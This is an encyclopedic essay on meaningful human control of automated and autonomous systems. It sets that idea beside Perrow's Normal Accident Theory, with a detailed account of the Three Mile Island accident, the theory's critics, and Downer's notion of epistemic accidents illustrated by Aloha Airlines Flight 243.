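# Meaningful human control in systems prone to normal accidents, and its historical models

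## What meaningful human control requires

Meaningful human control is the demand that people keep enough influence over automated systems to shape what the systems do and to answer for it afterwards. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, and writers on driverless cars, surgical robots and decision software have since taken it up. The underlying problem is older, since airlines, nuclear power stations and chemical plants have divided work between people and machines for decades and have a long record of how those divisions succeeded or failed. Part of that record concerns normal accidents. In Normal Accident Theory, which deals with complex technology with little slack between its parts, the term means an accident in which several failures interact in a way that neither the designers nor the operators anticipated. Operators are the people directly running or supervising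 a system, such as pilots, control-room staff or weapon crews.

Normal accidents raise the question of what a person can control when a system fails in a way nobody expected. If the answer is "nothing", then the demand for meaningful human control is either empty or, according to some critics, a disguised ban on such systems. The answer depends largely on what counts as control.

### Where the phrase came from

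*On Meaningful Human Control in High-Stakes Machine-Human Partnerships* (McCoy, Burkell and colleagues, 2019) traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to Thomas Adams's *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* (2001), an article in the US Army War College's quarterly about the rise of autonomous weapons and the challenge it posed to human control. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) credits Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, with bringing the phrase into diplomacy. From 2013, Article 36 circulated papers urging states to make meaningful human control over individual attacks a legal requirement.

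A substantial number of states welcomed the idea, though they had not welcomed calls for a pre-emptive ban. Abbink and colleagues attribute this partly to the fact that the phrase allowed a weapon to have some autonomous functions as long as people could control it, and did not require anyone to settle what "autonomy" meant. People without technical training could also understand the phrase. Smith (2017) suspects that its vagueness was also attractive, and warns that "control" has too many meanings for anyone to assume which one a speaker intends.

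*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper by Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 for a UN arms-control meeting in 2016, starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise substantive control. The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Someone who fires whenever a light comes on has causal power over the weapon, since nothing happens without the press, but adds no judgement to what the computer has already worked out.

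Roff and Moyes then list what strengthens human control over any technology. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user needs accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use. Someone must start the process while that information is still relevant, and there must be a way to intervene in time. Finally, identifiable people must face consequences for what they do or fail to do. Because Roff and Moyes take it as certain that all tools break, they ask designers to make systems degrade gracefully instead of failing all at once. They also allow that another system or process, instead of a person, may intervene, because some machines run faster than people can react. On that reading, an automatic protection such as a reactor trip, which acts by itself to keep a system within safe limits, can form part of human control.

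### The loop and the supervisor

Older terms describe a person's position relative to a machine's cycle, or loop, of sensing, deciding and acting. A system with a human in the loop waits for a person's input before it acts, while one with a human on the loop acts by itself as a person watches and can step in. The person on the loop exercises supervisory control, which means setting goals, monitoring the machine as it does the continuous work, and stepping in when needed, as an airline pilot does with an autopilot. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) hold that automation generally turns operators into supervisors rather than replacing them. Human-machine partnership is a wider term for an arrangement in which a person and an automated system share a task and affect each other's performance.

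Terms like "in the loop" describe a person's position but not what the person can do from there. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) that someone in the loop may be able to influence some parts of a process but not the morally important ones, or may lack the information and options to influence it well. Even a person who makes a large causal difference may be unable to respond properly under the circumstances, or may misjudge what the machine can do.

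An essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law rejects the loop as an unhelpful construct because meaningful human control concerned the processes and rules that people create and govern, and was never an argument for direct physical control over weapons. Wood argues similarly that even off-the-loop weapons, which select and engage targets with no human input or oversight at the time, can remain under control if people set operational constraints and targeting parameters beforehand. A cap on where and for how long a weapon may operate limits the damage from an unforeseen fault, provided the cap itself holds, but a rule about which targets the weapon may attack helps only if the weapon recognises them correctly.

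### Tracking and tracing

Most later writers build on the account by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, which adapts John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory from the philosophy of free will. In that theory, a person is responsible for an action if the mental process that produced it meets two conditions. The process must respond to reasons across a fair range of circumstances, so a severe phobia can excuse someone for not going out to help a stranger in the street. It must also be the person's own, so brainwashing excuses too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act, and revise both conditions to fit it.

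The reasons requirement becomes the tracking condition, under which a system under meaningful human control must respond, demonstrably and verifiably, to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software and equipment lie between the person and the effect. The term "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a commander relies on a system to find out whether children are present at a target. The system tracks their presence if it would report children if they were there and would not if they were absent. A good record so far does not establish this, because the condition also covers situations that may never arise. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error, but did so by detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled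 a husky in the snow a wolf.

They accept that no real system tracks reasons perfectly and that someone must set a threshold of reliability for each purpose. The reasons a system responds to may be those of its designers or of legislators rather than the operator's, and they may be bad. On this account, a commander who carries out an unlawful attack by knowingly using a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war has meaningful control over the weapon. The attack is still wrong, and the commander is culpable for it because of that control.

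Ownership becomes the tracing condition, which requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. The standard example is the drunk driver, who cannot drive responsibly at the moment of the crash but is responsible for it because of the earlier decision to drink.

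When a person relies on a machine, responsibility for an accident can lead back to someone else. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot who relies on a collision avoidance system. The pilot has a duty to check beforehand that the cockpit will allow him to do what he ought to do, and if he doesn't, responsibility for a later collision may lead back to that failure. But he cannot inspect everything himself. If he reasonably relied on engineers and inspectors who had not done their part, responsibility leads back to them. They argue that designers therefore owe operators a system that operators can check.

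The tracing condition requires the same person to understand how a weapon works and to accept responsibility for its use. It is not met if a programmer knows the weapon's limits but feels no responsibility for its use, while a commander accepts the responsibility but cannot follow how the weapon works. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore agree only in part with the legal scholar Mark Roorda, who holds that a weapon needs no human at the moment of attack if commanders have followed proper targeting procedures such as NATO's. They accept that control can work at a distance in time and space, but doubt that a procedure can give a commander the understanding it assumes. The commander would have to judge, among much else, how robust the software is against tampering and whether staff could deactivate the weapon at once.

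The phrase "possible effects" makes the tracing condition ambiguous for complex systems. If it means every effect that the parts could jointly produce, perhaps nobody understands a large chemical plant well enough to control it. If a general understanding of the plant and its main hazards is enough, many people meet the condition, but an accident can still surprise all of them.

### From philosophy to design

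Responsiveness to moral reasons is too abstract a condition for engineers to build to, so *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) derives four properties that a design team can work on.

1. The system has an explicit domain of use, which covers where it *ought* to operate as well as where it *can*, and the machine stays inside it. The model is the practice in automated driving of specifying the roads and conditions a car can handle. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add moral limits, and admit that these will remain blurred.
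2. People and machine have compatible pictures of the task, of their surroundings and of each other's limits. A driver who believes the car is steering, while the car's software treats the driver as steering, is the kind of mismatch they have in mind.
3. People have the ability and the authority to act on their responsibility.
4. Explicit links connect what the machine does with human decisions. Whoever makes a morally weighty decision should know at the time that they are responsible for it, and an investigator should be able to work back from an outcome to the decisions behind it.

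The property concerning ability and authority contains a small piece of logic that is useful well beyond AI. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take it from work on human-machine systems by Frank Flemisch and others, and one can write it as an ordering:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

Nobody should have authority over a task they are unable to perform, or responsibility for a task over which they have no authority. Ability includes time and tools as well as skill. A car that alerts its driver at the last second reduces the driver's ability, even if the manual says the driver is in charge. If the driver's responsibility stays the same, it exceeds their ability.

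Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues grant that societies have found morally acceptable arrangements in medicine and aviation safety, but think these do not carry over easily to systems that keep learning, have opaque reasoning, affect many people who never chose to use them, and may run with little supervision. This is a strong objection to copying an arrangement wholesale, but a weaker one to studying what operators in those industries could and could not do when their machines behaved unexpectedly.

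People can also agree on the phrase while wanting different things. Liu and Xu describe an analysis that finds each of its three words ambiguous. "Meaningful" may describe the control, or it may describe the human, as when only a trained radiologist should oversee software that reads X-rays. It may also refer to the things that matter in life and that people should not leave to machines. "Human" may mean the operator, the designer, the government or the person the system affects. "Control" may apply to a system's outputs, the data that went into it, or whether anyone uses it at all. A system can meet one of these demands while failing another. For example, an operator may be helpless in the last ten seconds before an accident, although a regulator had years in which to require a different design.

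Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, tries to combine the different versions into one that designers can use. He mainly distinguishes proximal control, which people and machines close to the operation exert over short periods, from distal control, which designers, regulators and society exert from further away and over longer periods. He places a possible remote supervisor around the machine and its user, followed by the designers, the trainers and the physical environment, and then government and the public. He asks who can exert control at each level, how they can do so, and how that control could improve. Operators improve it by learning on the job, while distal actors do so by deliberately changing the design, the training or the rules, often after something has gone wrong.

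Calvert derived his principles from published work in defence, driving and healthcare, so they show where that literature converges but do not by themselves show that a system built on them would be safer. One of the principles is redundancy, which means having backups for when something fails. Calvert says it had not previously been part of the theory of meaningful human control, although a safety engineer in aviation or nuclear power would have thought of it early.

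### Why anyone wants it, and what it costs

McCoy and colleagues sort the reasons for keeping people involved into moral judgement, responsibility and performance. People can bring empathy and a sense of context to a decision, and we give their decisions a moral weight that we do not give to a machine's. If a robot injures someone, the law needs a person or company to hold liable, but in American law it may be unclear who that is when nobody intended or could foresee the harm. Philosophers call such cases responsibility gaps. People can also improve performance by catching errors and helping a system recover, because they tend to go wrong in different ways from machines and can adapt to unusual cases. McCoy and colleagues cite the Australian government's automated debt calculation, which often overestimated the debts of people with very uneven incomes because its designers had not considered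 such people.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) make a similar case against autonomous weapons. They argue that such weapons could not obey the laws of war, would create an accountability gap and would violate human dignity. According to Calvert, their later work draws on these objections to define a person's role, which is to act as a fail-safe, attract accountability and exercise moral agency.

The reasons based on moral judgement and responsibility could still hold even if machines outperformed people at everything. The reason based on performance is an empirical claim that may stop being true, and McCoy and colleagues qualify it with the words "at least for now". Yet this reason matters most in a cockpit or a control room, because one purpose of keeping an operator there is to deal with whatever the designers did not think of. McCoy and colleagues note that aviation still treats pilots as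 essential for overseeing the autopilot, even though pilots are a frequent cause of accidents and can lose skills they seldom use.

They acknowledge other drawbacks. Handing a task back and forth between machine and person creates new problems, and adding points for human decision slows a system down. Human judgement may be consistently worse than the machine's, or more biased, and an automated escrow service may be useful precisely because nobody can interfere with it. Abbink and colleagues also warn against overrating human control, noting that a self-driving car cannot be drunk. Smith raises the less familiar concern that a bias in favour of human authority could hinder the use of machines that restrain people, such as systems that limit the lethal force a human has initiated.

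McCoy and colleagues illustrate the most relevant drawback of human control with an imagined network of automated cars that cross an intersection at high speed, passing close to one another. This is safe because each car can plan around the others' known movements. If the occupants can intervene, every car must monitor the others, predict their movements and react under uncertainty, and the effects spread through the network. The loss could outweigh the benefit even if each human decision, taken singly, were better than the automated one.

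This is a thought experiment, not backed by measurements, but the mechanism is plausible and doesn't depend on people being careless or slow. The damage comes from tight coupling, a lack of slack between the parts that lets a disturbance in one spread to the rest before anyone can step in. The example is a reason not to give every occupant an override, but it doesn't count against control by the people who decide how fast the cars may go, how much space to leave between them and when to shut the crossing.

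### Five conditions

These accounts differ, but they require much the same things of the person who is supposed to be in control. The following list summarizes what they share, though none of them contains it in this form.

- **Knowledge.** The person understands what the system is for, what it can do and what is going on around it.
- **Time.** The information arrives, and the person can act on it, while action still makes a difference.
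- **Authority.** The person may change what the system does, and the system gives effect to the change.
- **Competence.** The person has the skill, training and tools to use that authority well.
- **Responsibility.** The person knows that they will have to answer for the outcome, and their share of the blame does not exceed their power to affect it.

Boardman and Butcher's definition, which Liu and Xu cite, already includes both knowledge and time. It describes the capacity to make informed choices in time to influence a system, whether to get a desired result or to limit harm. Authority and competence come from the ordering in Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, and responsibility comes from nearly every author. Tracking is left out because it is a condition on the machine, not the person. A normal accident threatens knowledge first, since by definition nobody anticipated the interaction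 under way. Where the coupling is tight, it also takes away the time an operator might have used to work out what is happening. An operator who loses both can still have authority, and so be formally in charge of a system they do not understand and cannot stop in time.

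## How complex, tightly coupled systems fail

Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, developed Normal Accident Theory to explain how operators can lose knowledge and time together. His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. He set out the theory in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) and then at length in the book *Normal Accidents* (1984).

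Perrow starts from the premise that nothing people design, build and run is perfect. Faults can lie in the design, the equipment, the procedures, the operators, the supplies or the environment. Engineers therefore add backups, buffers and alarms, which deal with the failures that someone anticipated. Occasionally, two or more failures combine in a way that nobody anticipated and get past the safeguards. Each failure may be trivial by itself, such as a stuck valve or a hidden warning light. According to Perrow, the chance of such a combination depends on how the system's parts affect each other, and the damage depends on how much slack there is between them.

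### Complexity and coupling

A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect each other in unplanned, hidden or hard-to-understand ways. The opposite is a linear system, which may have thousands of parts, but they affect each other in an expected order, so people can usually see what has gone wrong. Complexity in this sense differs from sophistication. John Downer notes in *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010) that a sheet of advanced composite material is sophisticated but simple, because it has few interacting elements. Perrow considers the jet engine less complex than the piston engine that came before it.

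In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his own theory, Perrow lists the characteristics of each kind of system:

| Complex systems | Linear systems |
|---|---|
| Parts close together | Parts spread out |
| Common-mode connections | Dedicated connections |
| Interconnected subsystems | Separate subsystems |
| Few possible substitutions | Easy substitutions |
| Feedback loops | Few feedback loops |
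| Multiple, interacting controls | Single-purpose, separate controls |
| Indirect information | Direct information |
| Limited understanding | Extensive understanding |

A common-mode connection exists where one component serves several others, so that its failure disables them all. This undermines the usual argument for backups. If a pump and its backup each fail once in a thousand demands, and the failures are independent, both will fail together only once in a million. This calculation does not hold if both draw on the same power supply. Subsystems also become interconnected when, for example, a chemical plant uses waste heat from one stage to warm another. This saves fuel but lets a problem in one stage spread to the other. Information is indirect when operators cannot see the process and have to infer its state from gauges.

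Tight coupling, the lack of slack between parts, is a separate property. Perrow's 1981 article still treats "highly interactive" and "tightly coupled" as much the same thing, but his later list distinguishes them:

| Tightly coupled systems | Loosely coupled systems |
|---|---|
| The process cannot wait | The process can wait |
| Steps run in a fixed order | The order can change |
| Only one method reaches the goal | Other methods are available |
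| Little slack in supplies, equipment or staff | Slack in resources |
| Buffers and backups exist only where designers put them | Buffers and backups may also turn up by luck |
| Few substitutes, all planned in advance | Substitutes may turn up by luck |

The last two rows matter most for human control. People running a loosely coupled system can improvise a remedy for a failure that no designer imagined. In a tightly coupled system, they mostly have to rely on remedies that the designers built in, which were designed for failures they could imagine.

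### Where systems fall on the chart

Perrow combines the two properties in a four-cell chart. One axis runs from linear to complex interactions, and the other from loose to tight coupling.

A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Temperature, pressure and water level affect one another, and operators can monitor them only through instruments. Operators also cannot pause the process, because the fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down.

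A dam is tightly coupled but linear. When one part gives way, the staff can understand what is happening but cannot stop the failure from spreading to other parts. Perrow attributes such accidents to the failed component, not to the system's characteristics. A warning can still save lives, as it did when the Teton dam in the United States failed and only a few people died.

A university is complex but loosely coupled. Its departments, courses and committees affect each other in unplanned ways, and Perrow says that people there value the surprises. If a teacher is absent, someone else can take the class. The university can delay or retract a mistaken decision, and students can take courses in a different order.

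An assembly line is linear and, on Perrow's chart, loosely coupled. A fault in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with a fault near the end, and a half-built car can usually stay where it is until someone fixes the problem. Downer, who is sympathetic to the theory, nevertheless calls assembly lines tightly coupled because a single failure halts the whole line. He is right if coupling means how quickly a stoppage spreads, but Perrow is right if it means how little time people have to act, because a stopped line gives them time.

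A system's position on Perrow's chart can also change. Air traffic control was more tightly coupled until separation rules and narrow routes gave aircraft more slack. Perrow thinks most industries reduce complexity and coupling when they can, but some processes need both, and others are cheaper with both. He describes Canadian nuclear reactors as reportedly more forgiving than American ones but far less efficient. Combining complexity with tight coupling also creates conflicting demands, because authority has to be centralised for a fast response but left with operators so that they can work out what is happening.

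### What "normal" means

Perrow calls an accident normal when it arises from the characteristics of the system itself. He does not mean that such accidents happen often. *Book Review*, a teaching text from Ohio University, quotes his comparison: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once."

Simple arithmetic shows how an accident can be both very improbable and almost inevitable. A system with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs of parts, and far more groups of three or four, so no one can examine every combination. Suppose that a system has *N* harmful combinations of small failures, each with the same small probability *p* of occurring over its working life. If they are independent, the probability that at least one occurs is

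1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With a billion combinations and a one-in-a-billion chance for each, the chance that at least one occurs is about 63 per cent. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody knows either one for a real plant, but Downer explains such accidents with essentially this reasoning. He also thinks the same normal accident is unlikely to happen twice, because each particular combination remains a one-in-a-billion event.

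Complexity and coupling make a system liable to turn ordinary failures into an accident, but they do not cause one by themselves. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a short commentary on the book, points out that they are standing features of a system, whereas an accident is an event and needs other events to set it off.

In a component failure accident, parts fail in a sequence that someone anticipated or could have anticipated, as when a weak section of a dam gives way. Perrow says these accidents are preventable and far more common than normal accidents. They persist in dangerous industries partly because of pressure to produce, which also increases the number of small failures that can combine. In the purest kind of normal accident, there is no such pressure and no designer, manager or operator has done anything seriously wrong.

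The 1981 article describes four features of a normal accident. The warnings make sense only in retrospect. Several pieces of equipment or design fail. Operators make errors that people often do not recognise as errors until they understand the accident. The failures together do far more harm than the sum of what each would do alone. Perrow contrasts this with the "discrete" accident, in which one thing goes wrong, the backups work, and engineers can fix the fault. He argues that owners prefer to describe their accidents as discrete because people are then less likely to suspect the system. Babcock & Wilcox, which built the reactor at Three Mile Island, described the accident there as discrete, saying that a valve had failed and the operators had not followed the correct procedure.

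### Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979

The reactor in Unit 2 heated water in a sealed, high-pressure circuit called the primary system. This water passed through steam generators, where it boiled water in a separate, secondary circuit, and the steam drove the turbine. A tank on the primary system, the pressurizer, held water with a cushion of steam above it. The operators used the water level in this tank to judge whether the whole primary system had enough water. A relief valve on top of the tank opened when the pressure rose too high. If it stuck open, the operators could shut a second valve, the block valve.

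At 36 seconds past 4:00 a.m., with the reactor at 97 per cent power, the pumps that supplied feedwater to the steam generators began to stop. The probable cause was water that had leaked into the air system controlling the valves of a purification unit, a fault that had happened at least twice before. Within two seconds the turbine shut down automatically. Alarms immediately alerted the operators to the shutdown, which they had trained for.

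Without feedwater, the primary water grew hotter and expanded, and the pressure rose. The relief valve opened, and eight seconds into the accident the control rods dropped into the core and stopped the chain reaction. Up to this point the automatic protection had worked. But radioactive decay was still heating the core at about 6 per cent of the earlier rate.

Three emergency feedwater pumps had started automatically, and at 14 seconds an operator noted that they were running. He did not notice that a valve on each of the two emergency lines was shut, which kept water from reaching the steam generators. Two lights on the panel showed that the valves were shut, but a yellow maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why he missed the other. The crew could have known about the shut valves, but the panel made them easy to overlook.

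The operators had much less chance of knowing that the relief valve was stuck open. It should have closed at 13 seconds, when the pressure had fallen far enough, but it stayed open and coolant began to escape. A light on the panel correctly indicated that the electric power used to open the valve was off, and the operators assumed that the valve had shut. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* says more briefly that the instruments indicated a closed valve, which is how the crew understood them.

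By 48 seconds the pressure was falling while the water level in the pressurizer rose, because an extra pump was adding water faster than the open valve let it out. After about a minute and 45 seconds the steam generators boiled dry, so the coolant heated up, expanded and pushed the level higher. At two minutes the pressure dropped sharply, and two large emergency pumps automatically began injecting about 1,000 gallons a minute into the primary system.

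About two and a half minutes later Edward Frederick, one of the two control-room operators, shut down one of these pumps and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. He testified that the rapidly rising water level in the pressurizer had made him think too much water was being injected. Operators had learned never to let the system "go solid" (fill completely with water), because without the cushion of steam they would have trouble controlling the pressure. His reasoning was sound if the level in the pressurizer showed how much water was in the reactor.

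At this moment it did not, and the crew had no direct way to check. The NRC explains that the reactor vessel had no water-level instrument because the vessel was always full in normal operation. The operators could see that pressure was falling while coolant temperature stayed constant, which together pointed to a leak. To recognise it, they would have had to trust those readings over the level they had been trained to watch.

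Five and a half minutes into the accident, the water in the core began to boil. Steam pushed water out of the reactor and into the pressurizer, where the level rose again. From then on, the reactor was losing water but appeared from the gauge to have too much. The operators responded by draining more coolant through another pipe.

Eight minutes into the accident, someone discovered that the steam generators were getting no emergency feedwater. Craig Faust, the other operator, scanned the panel, found the two shut valves and opened them. They had been shut for a test two days earlier, but investigators could not establish whether anyone had reopened them. The eight-minute loss of emergency feedwater had no significant effect on the outcome, although it distracted the crew from the leak.

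More signs of the leak appeared. At 4:11 an alarm signalled high water in the sump of the containment building, and at 4:20 instruments showed more neutrons in the core than normal, another effect of steam bubbles. The pipe below the relief valve was also hot. Under one emergency procedure, 200°F meant an open valve, and another required operators to shut the block valve at 130°F. But the pipe usually ran hot because of a slight leak, and the shift supervisor, William Zewe, recalled earlier readings of about 198°F. He remembered a reading of about 230°F that morning and attributed it to heat left over from the valve's brief opening, but the recorded temperature reached 285°F.

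The crew therefore had enough information to find the fault, but it was mixed with a lot of other information. More than a hundred alarms had sounded within minutes. Faust later said he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel because it gave them no useful information. George Kunder, the superintendent of technical support, arrived at about 4:45 and was just as puzzled, because he had never seen the level so high while the pressure was low.

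Shortly after 5:00, the pumps that circulated coolant through the core began to shake violently because they were pumping steam as well as water. The operators feared damage to the pumps and pipes, so they shut down two pumps at 5:14 and the other two 27 minutes later. As far as they knew, this protected the equipment, but it also ended the forced flow of water through the core.

On a conference call shortly after 6:00, Leland Rogers, the Babcock & Wilcox representative at the site, asked whether the block valve was shut. The crew shut it at 6:22, two hours and 22 minutes after the relief valve had opened. It is uncertain whether his question prompted them. Frederick testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested closing the valve, but also that the crew did it because they could think of nothing else. Perrow attributes the decision to the insight of someone who had just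 arrived.

Closing the valve stopped the loss of coolant, but the crew still did not realize how much water was missing. They did not restore the high-pressure injection for almost another hour, and then kept it on for only 18 minutes. By that time as much as two-thirds of the core had been out of the water. Part of the core melted, but the NRC found no detectable health effects on workers or the public from the small radioactive release.

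The accident would have stayed minor if the crew had left the emergency pumps on or shut the block valve early. They had the authority to do either, and a fair amount of time, because the core took well over an hour to become uncovered. But they did not have a correct picture of the reactor, so the case illustrates interactive complexity better than tight coupling. In the first few seconds the automatic systems acted too quickly for anyone to follow, but the crew made the worst decisions later and deliberately.

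### Did anyone foresee it?

Perrow counts four failures: the feedwater system, the shut emergency valves, the relief valve and its misleading indicator. Three had happened before, and he believes operators would have handled any one of them easily if it had occurred alone. The shut valves, however, did little physical harm and interacted with the other failures mainly by taking up the crew's attention.

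The claim that the combination was unforeseen is more doubtful, and much of the evidence against it comes from Perrow's own article. On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had the same kind of Babcock & Wilcox equipment as Three Mile Island. The level in the pressurizer rose while the pressure in the core fell, and the operators cut back the emergency injection. The plant was running at only about 9 per cent of capacity, and they found the open valve before it did any damage. Kelley, an engineer who investigated for Babcock & Wilcox, wrote a memo recommending that the company warn other plants not to cut the injection too early. The memo moved slowly between departments, and the company sent it to the plants only after the Three Mile Island accident. A second engineer, Michelson of the Tennessee Valley Authority, independently described the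 same sequence in a report that reached Babcock & Wilcox in April 1978. The company replied nine months later that it had considered these matters.

Andrew Hopkins's *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001) attributes the accident to management failures, particularly in communicating information, and concludes that it was not a normal accident in Perrow's sense. The President's Commission on the accident (the Kemeny Commission) also found institutional failures alongside human and mechanical ones, and judged that deficient training had left the operators unprepared.

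Perrow, who wrote a paper for the Commission, replies that these warnings stand out only because we know what happened next. Power companies were sending the NRC about 2,000 reports of significant events a year. The manager who failed to act on the Kelley memo said he gave it a low priority because of other pressing safety work, and Perrow believes him. Perrow adds that a warning would have helped the crew only if they had known which kind of accident they were in. Babcock & Wilcox's training department said operators already had instructions not to cut the injection during a loss of coolant, but the crew did not know they were losing coolant.

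This reply is a good answer to the idea that one more memo would have been enough, but a weaker answer to Hopkins, because Kelley and Michelson had described the mechanism as well as the danger. The crew could have followed an instruction to leave the pumps on whenever the pressure was falling, whatever the level in the pressurizer, without diagnosing anything. The people in the control room could not understand the accident, but at least two engineers elsewhere had understood its central mechanism more than a year before. Three Mile Island is therefore a borderline case if a normal accident is one that neither designers nor operators anticipated.

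### How well the theory holds up

Perrow does not count most of the famous disasters of the 1980s as normal accidents, which he also calls system accidents. *Accidents, Normal* says that Bhopal, Chernobyl, the space shuttle *Challenger* and the *Exxon Valdez* were not truly system accidents. In each case designers, managers and workers made large mistakes, and people could clearly have avoided the accident. At Bhopal, gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in 1984. The US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential, but the other conditions for a catastrophe were absent. Perrow infers that a catastrophe, like a normal accident, requires many conditions to occur together.

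These exclusions lend some support to Hopkins's *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999), which argues that the theory applies to very few accidents and that its concepts are too ill-defined to determine which ones. If Hopkins is also right about Three Mile Island, the theory's standard example is not one of them.

Downer accepts that the category is small but denies that this is a defect, because Perrow never claimed that most accidents were normal and other theories can deal with the rest. As for the definitions, Downer treats the normal accident as an ideal type, which can be useful even if people disagree about whether a particular accident fits it. This is a fair defence of the claim that some accidents are unavoidable, but it does not help anyone use the chart to decide which industries are dangerous, since that requires a way to measure complexity and coupling.

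In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Nancy Leveson, Nicolas Dulac and colleagues (2009) accept that complexity and coupling make systems riskier, but object to how Perrow measures them, because he places whole industries on his chart as though every plant in an industry had the same design. For example, he classes space missions as tightly coupled, although spacecraft designers use conservative, loosely coupled designs. They also quote his admission that he may have placed systems on the chart partly from a rough idea of how often they had accidents, in which case the chart cannot explain those accidents.

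Leveson and colleagues add that the accident record does not match Perrow's chart. He puts commercial aircraft and nuclear weapons among the complex, tightly coupled systems, yet commercial aircraft have a remarkably low accident rate and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. Mining sits relatively low on the chart but has always been dangerous. However, the theory predicts only where *normal* accidents will occur, and most deaths in mines could come from component failures, which weakens the objection. A fair test would have to count the two kinds of accident separately, which again raises the problem of telling them apart.

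Perrow cites one attempt to measure complexity and coupling. Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker defined both for petrochemical plants and tested Perrow's scheme on that industry. Perrow reports that the results supported and even extended the theory. Testing within a single industry avoids comparing mines with aircraft, but it leaves the rest of the chart untested.

The bare claim that normal accidents will happen sooner or later is also close to untestable. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* observes that no accident-free record, however long, rules out a future normal accident. Whether an accident counts as normal can also depend on where an analyst draws the system's boundary. As the Kelley memo shows, nobody in the system foresaw the accident if the system is the control room and the reactor, but somebody did if it includes the manufacturer. Researchers can test the claim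 that normal accidents happen more often in systems with more complexity and tighter coupling, at least if they define both properties before they look at the accidents.

### Accidents from false but reasonable beliefs

Downer proposes a second kind of unavoidable accident, in addition to Perrow's normal accidents. This "epistemic accident" occurs because an engineering assumption turns out to be false even though engineers had good reasons to believe it. Perrow and his critics, by contrast, mostly agree that people could, in principle, prevent all accidents other than normal ones.

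His example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. On 28 April 1988, an 18-foot strip of the fuselage tore off a Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet over Hawaii, and a flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, was killed. The pilots were confused by what had happened, but they found that they could still control the aircraft and landed it at the nearest suitable airport. They were able to do this without knowing why the fuselage had failed.

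Boeing had planned for tears in the fuselage. Straps divided the metal skin into panels ten inches square, so that a crack would turn at a strap and a single panel would flap open, releasing the pressure safely. The design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches. Engineers knew that tiny cracks could form around rivet holes, but believed that none could grow from an undetectable size to 40 inches between inspections. On Flight 243, many such cracks along one line of rivets suddenly joined into a crack too long for the straps to stop.

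Boeing had tested the design too. Engineers drove 15-inch blades through a pressurized section of fuselage, and the skin opened safely, as they expected. They also pressurized and depressurized half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number planned for the aircraft's life, and found no major cracks. But that fuselage was new, properly bonded and in a dry laboratory. The Aloha aircraft dated from 1969 and had flown for years in warm, salty air, which had corroded the metal where the bonding between its sheets was poor. The designers had used their theory of metal fatigue to decide what to test, so the tests were unlikely to reveal what the theory left out.

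By Perrow's criteria this was a component failure accident, since one major part failed from a known cause, metal fatigue. Downer argues that it was still unavoidable, but as an epistemic accident rather than a normal one. A normal accident comes from a chance combination of familiar faults and is more likely in complex, tightly coupled systems, whereas an epistemic accident comes from a mistake about how the world works and is more likely where engineers use new materials or designs. Epistemic accidents are also likely to happen again until someone discovers the mistake. In 1954, for example, metal fatigue destroyed a de Havilland Comet airliner, and investigators could not work out the cause because the wreckage was lost at sea. Metal fatigue destroyed a second Comet within four months.

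Engineers can therefore learn more from an epistemic accident. They learn little about valves from one that sticks, whereas Flight 243 changed how the industry understood fatigue and inspected ageing aircraft. Downer thinks this explains why aircraft manufacturers were slow to replace aluminium with composite materials. They had decades of experience with aluminium, much of it from accidents, and would have had to start again with composites. Perrow, by contrast, counts aviation's exotic new materials among the things that make modern aircraft safe.

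The example is open to dispute because the official investigation criticised Aloha's maintenance, though the airline protested that it had complied with the rules. Downer's case does not depend on Flight 243, however, because he also argues from general premises. If some accidents result from false beliefs, and even the best engineering knowledge is uncertain, he reasons, then epistemic accidents must exist. Strictly, the premises show only that they can exist, because uncertain beliefs may still be true. Engineers rely on so many uncertain beliefs that it would be surprising if none were both well supported and dangerously wrong, but the argument does not show how common these accidents are.

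Downer's distinction also fits Three Mile Island less neatly than he suggests. He says that the accident might not recur in ten thousand years of running the same plant, and that it did not challenge what engineers believed. That may be true of the full combination of failures, including the maintenance tag, but the most damaging part had already happened at Davis-Besse 18 months earlier. Both crews assumed that a high level in the pressurizer meant plenty of water in the reactor. This was reasonable in normal operation but false once a leak had lowered the pressure enough for the water to boil. By 1979 Kelley and Michelson had given the manufacturer reason to doubt the assumption, but the operators' training and instruments still depended on it.

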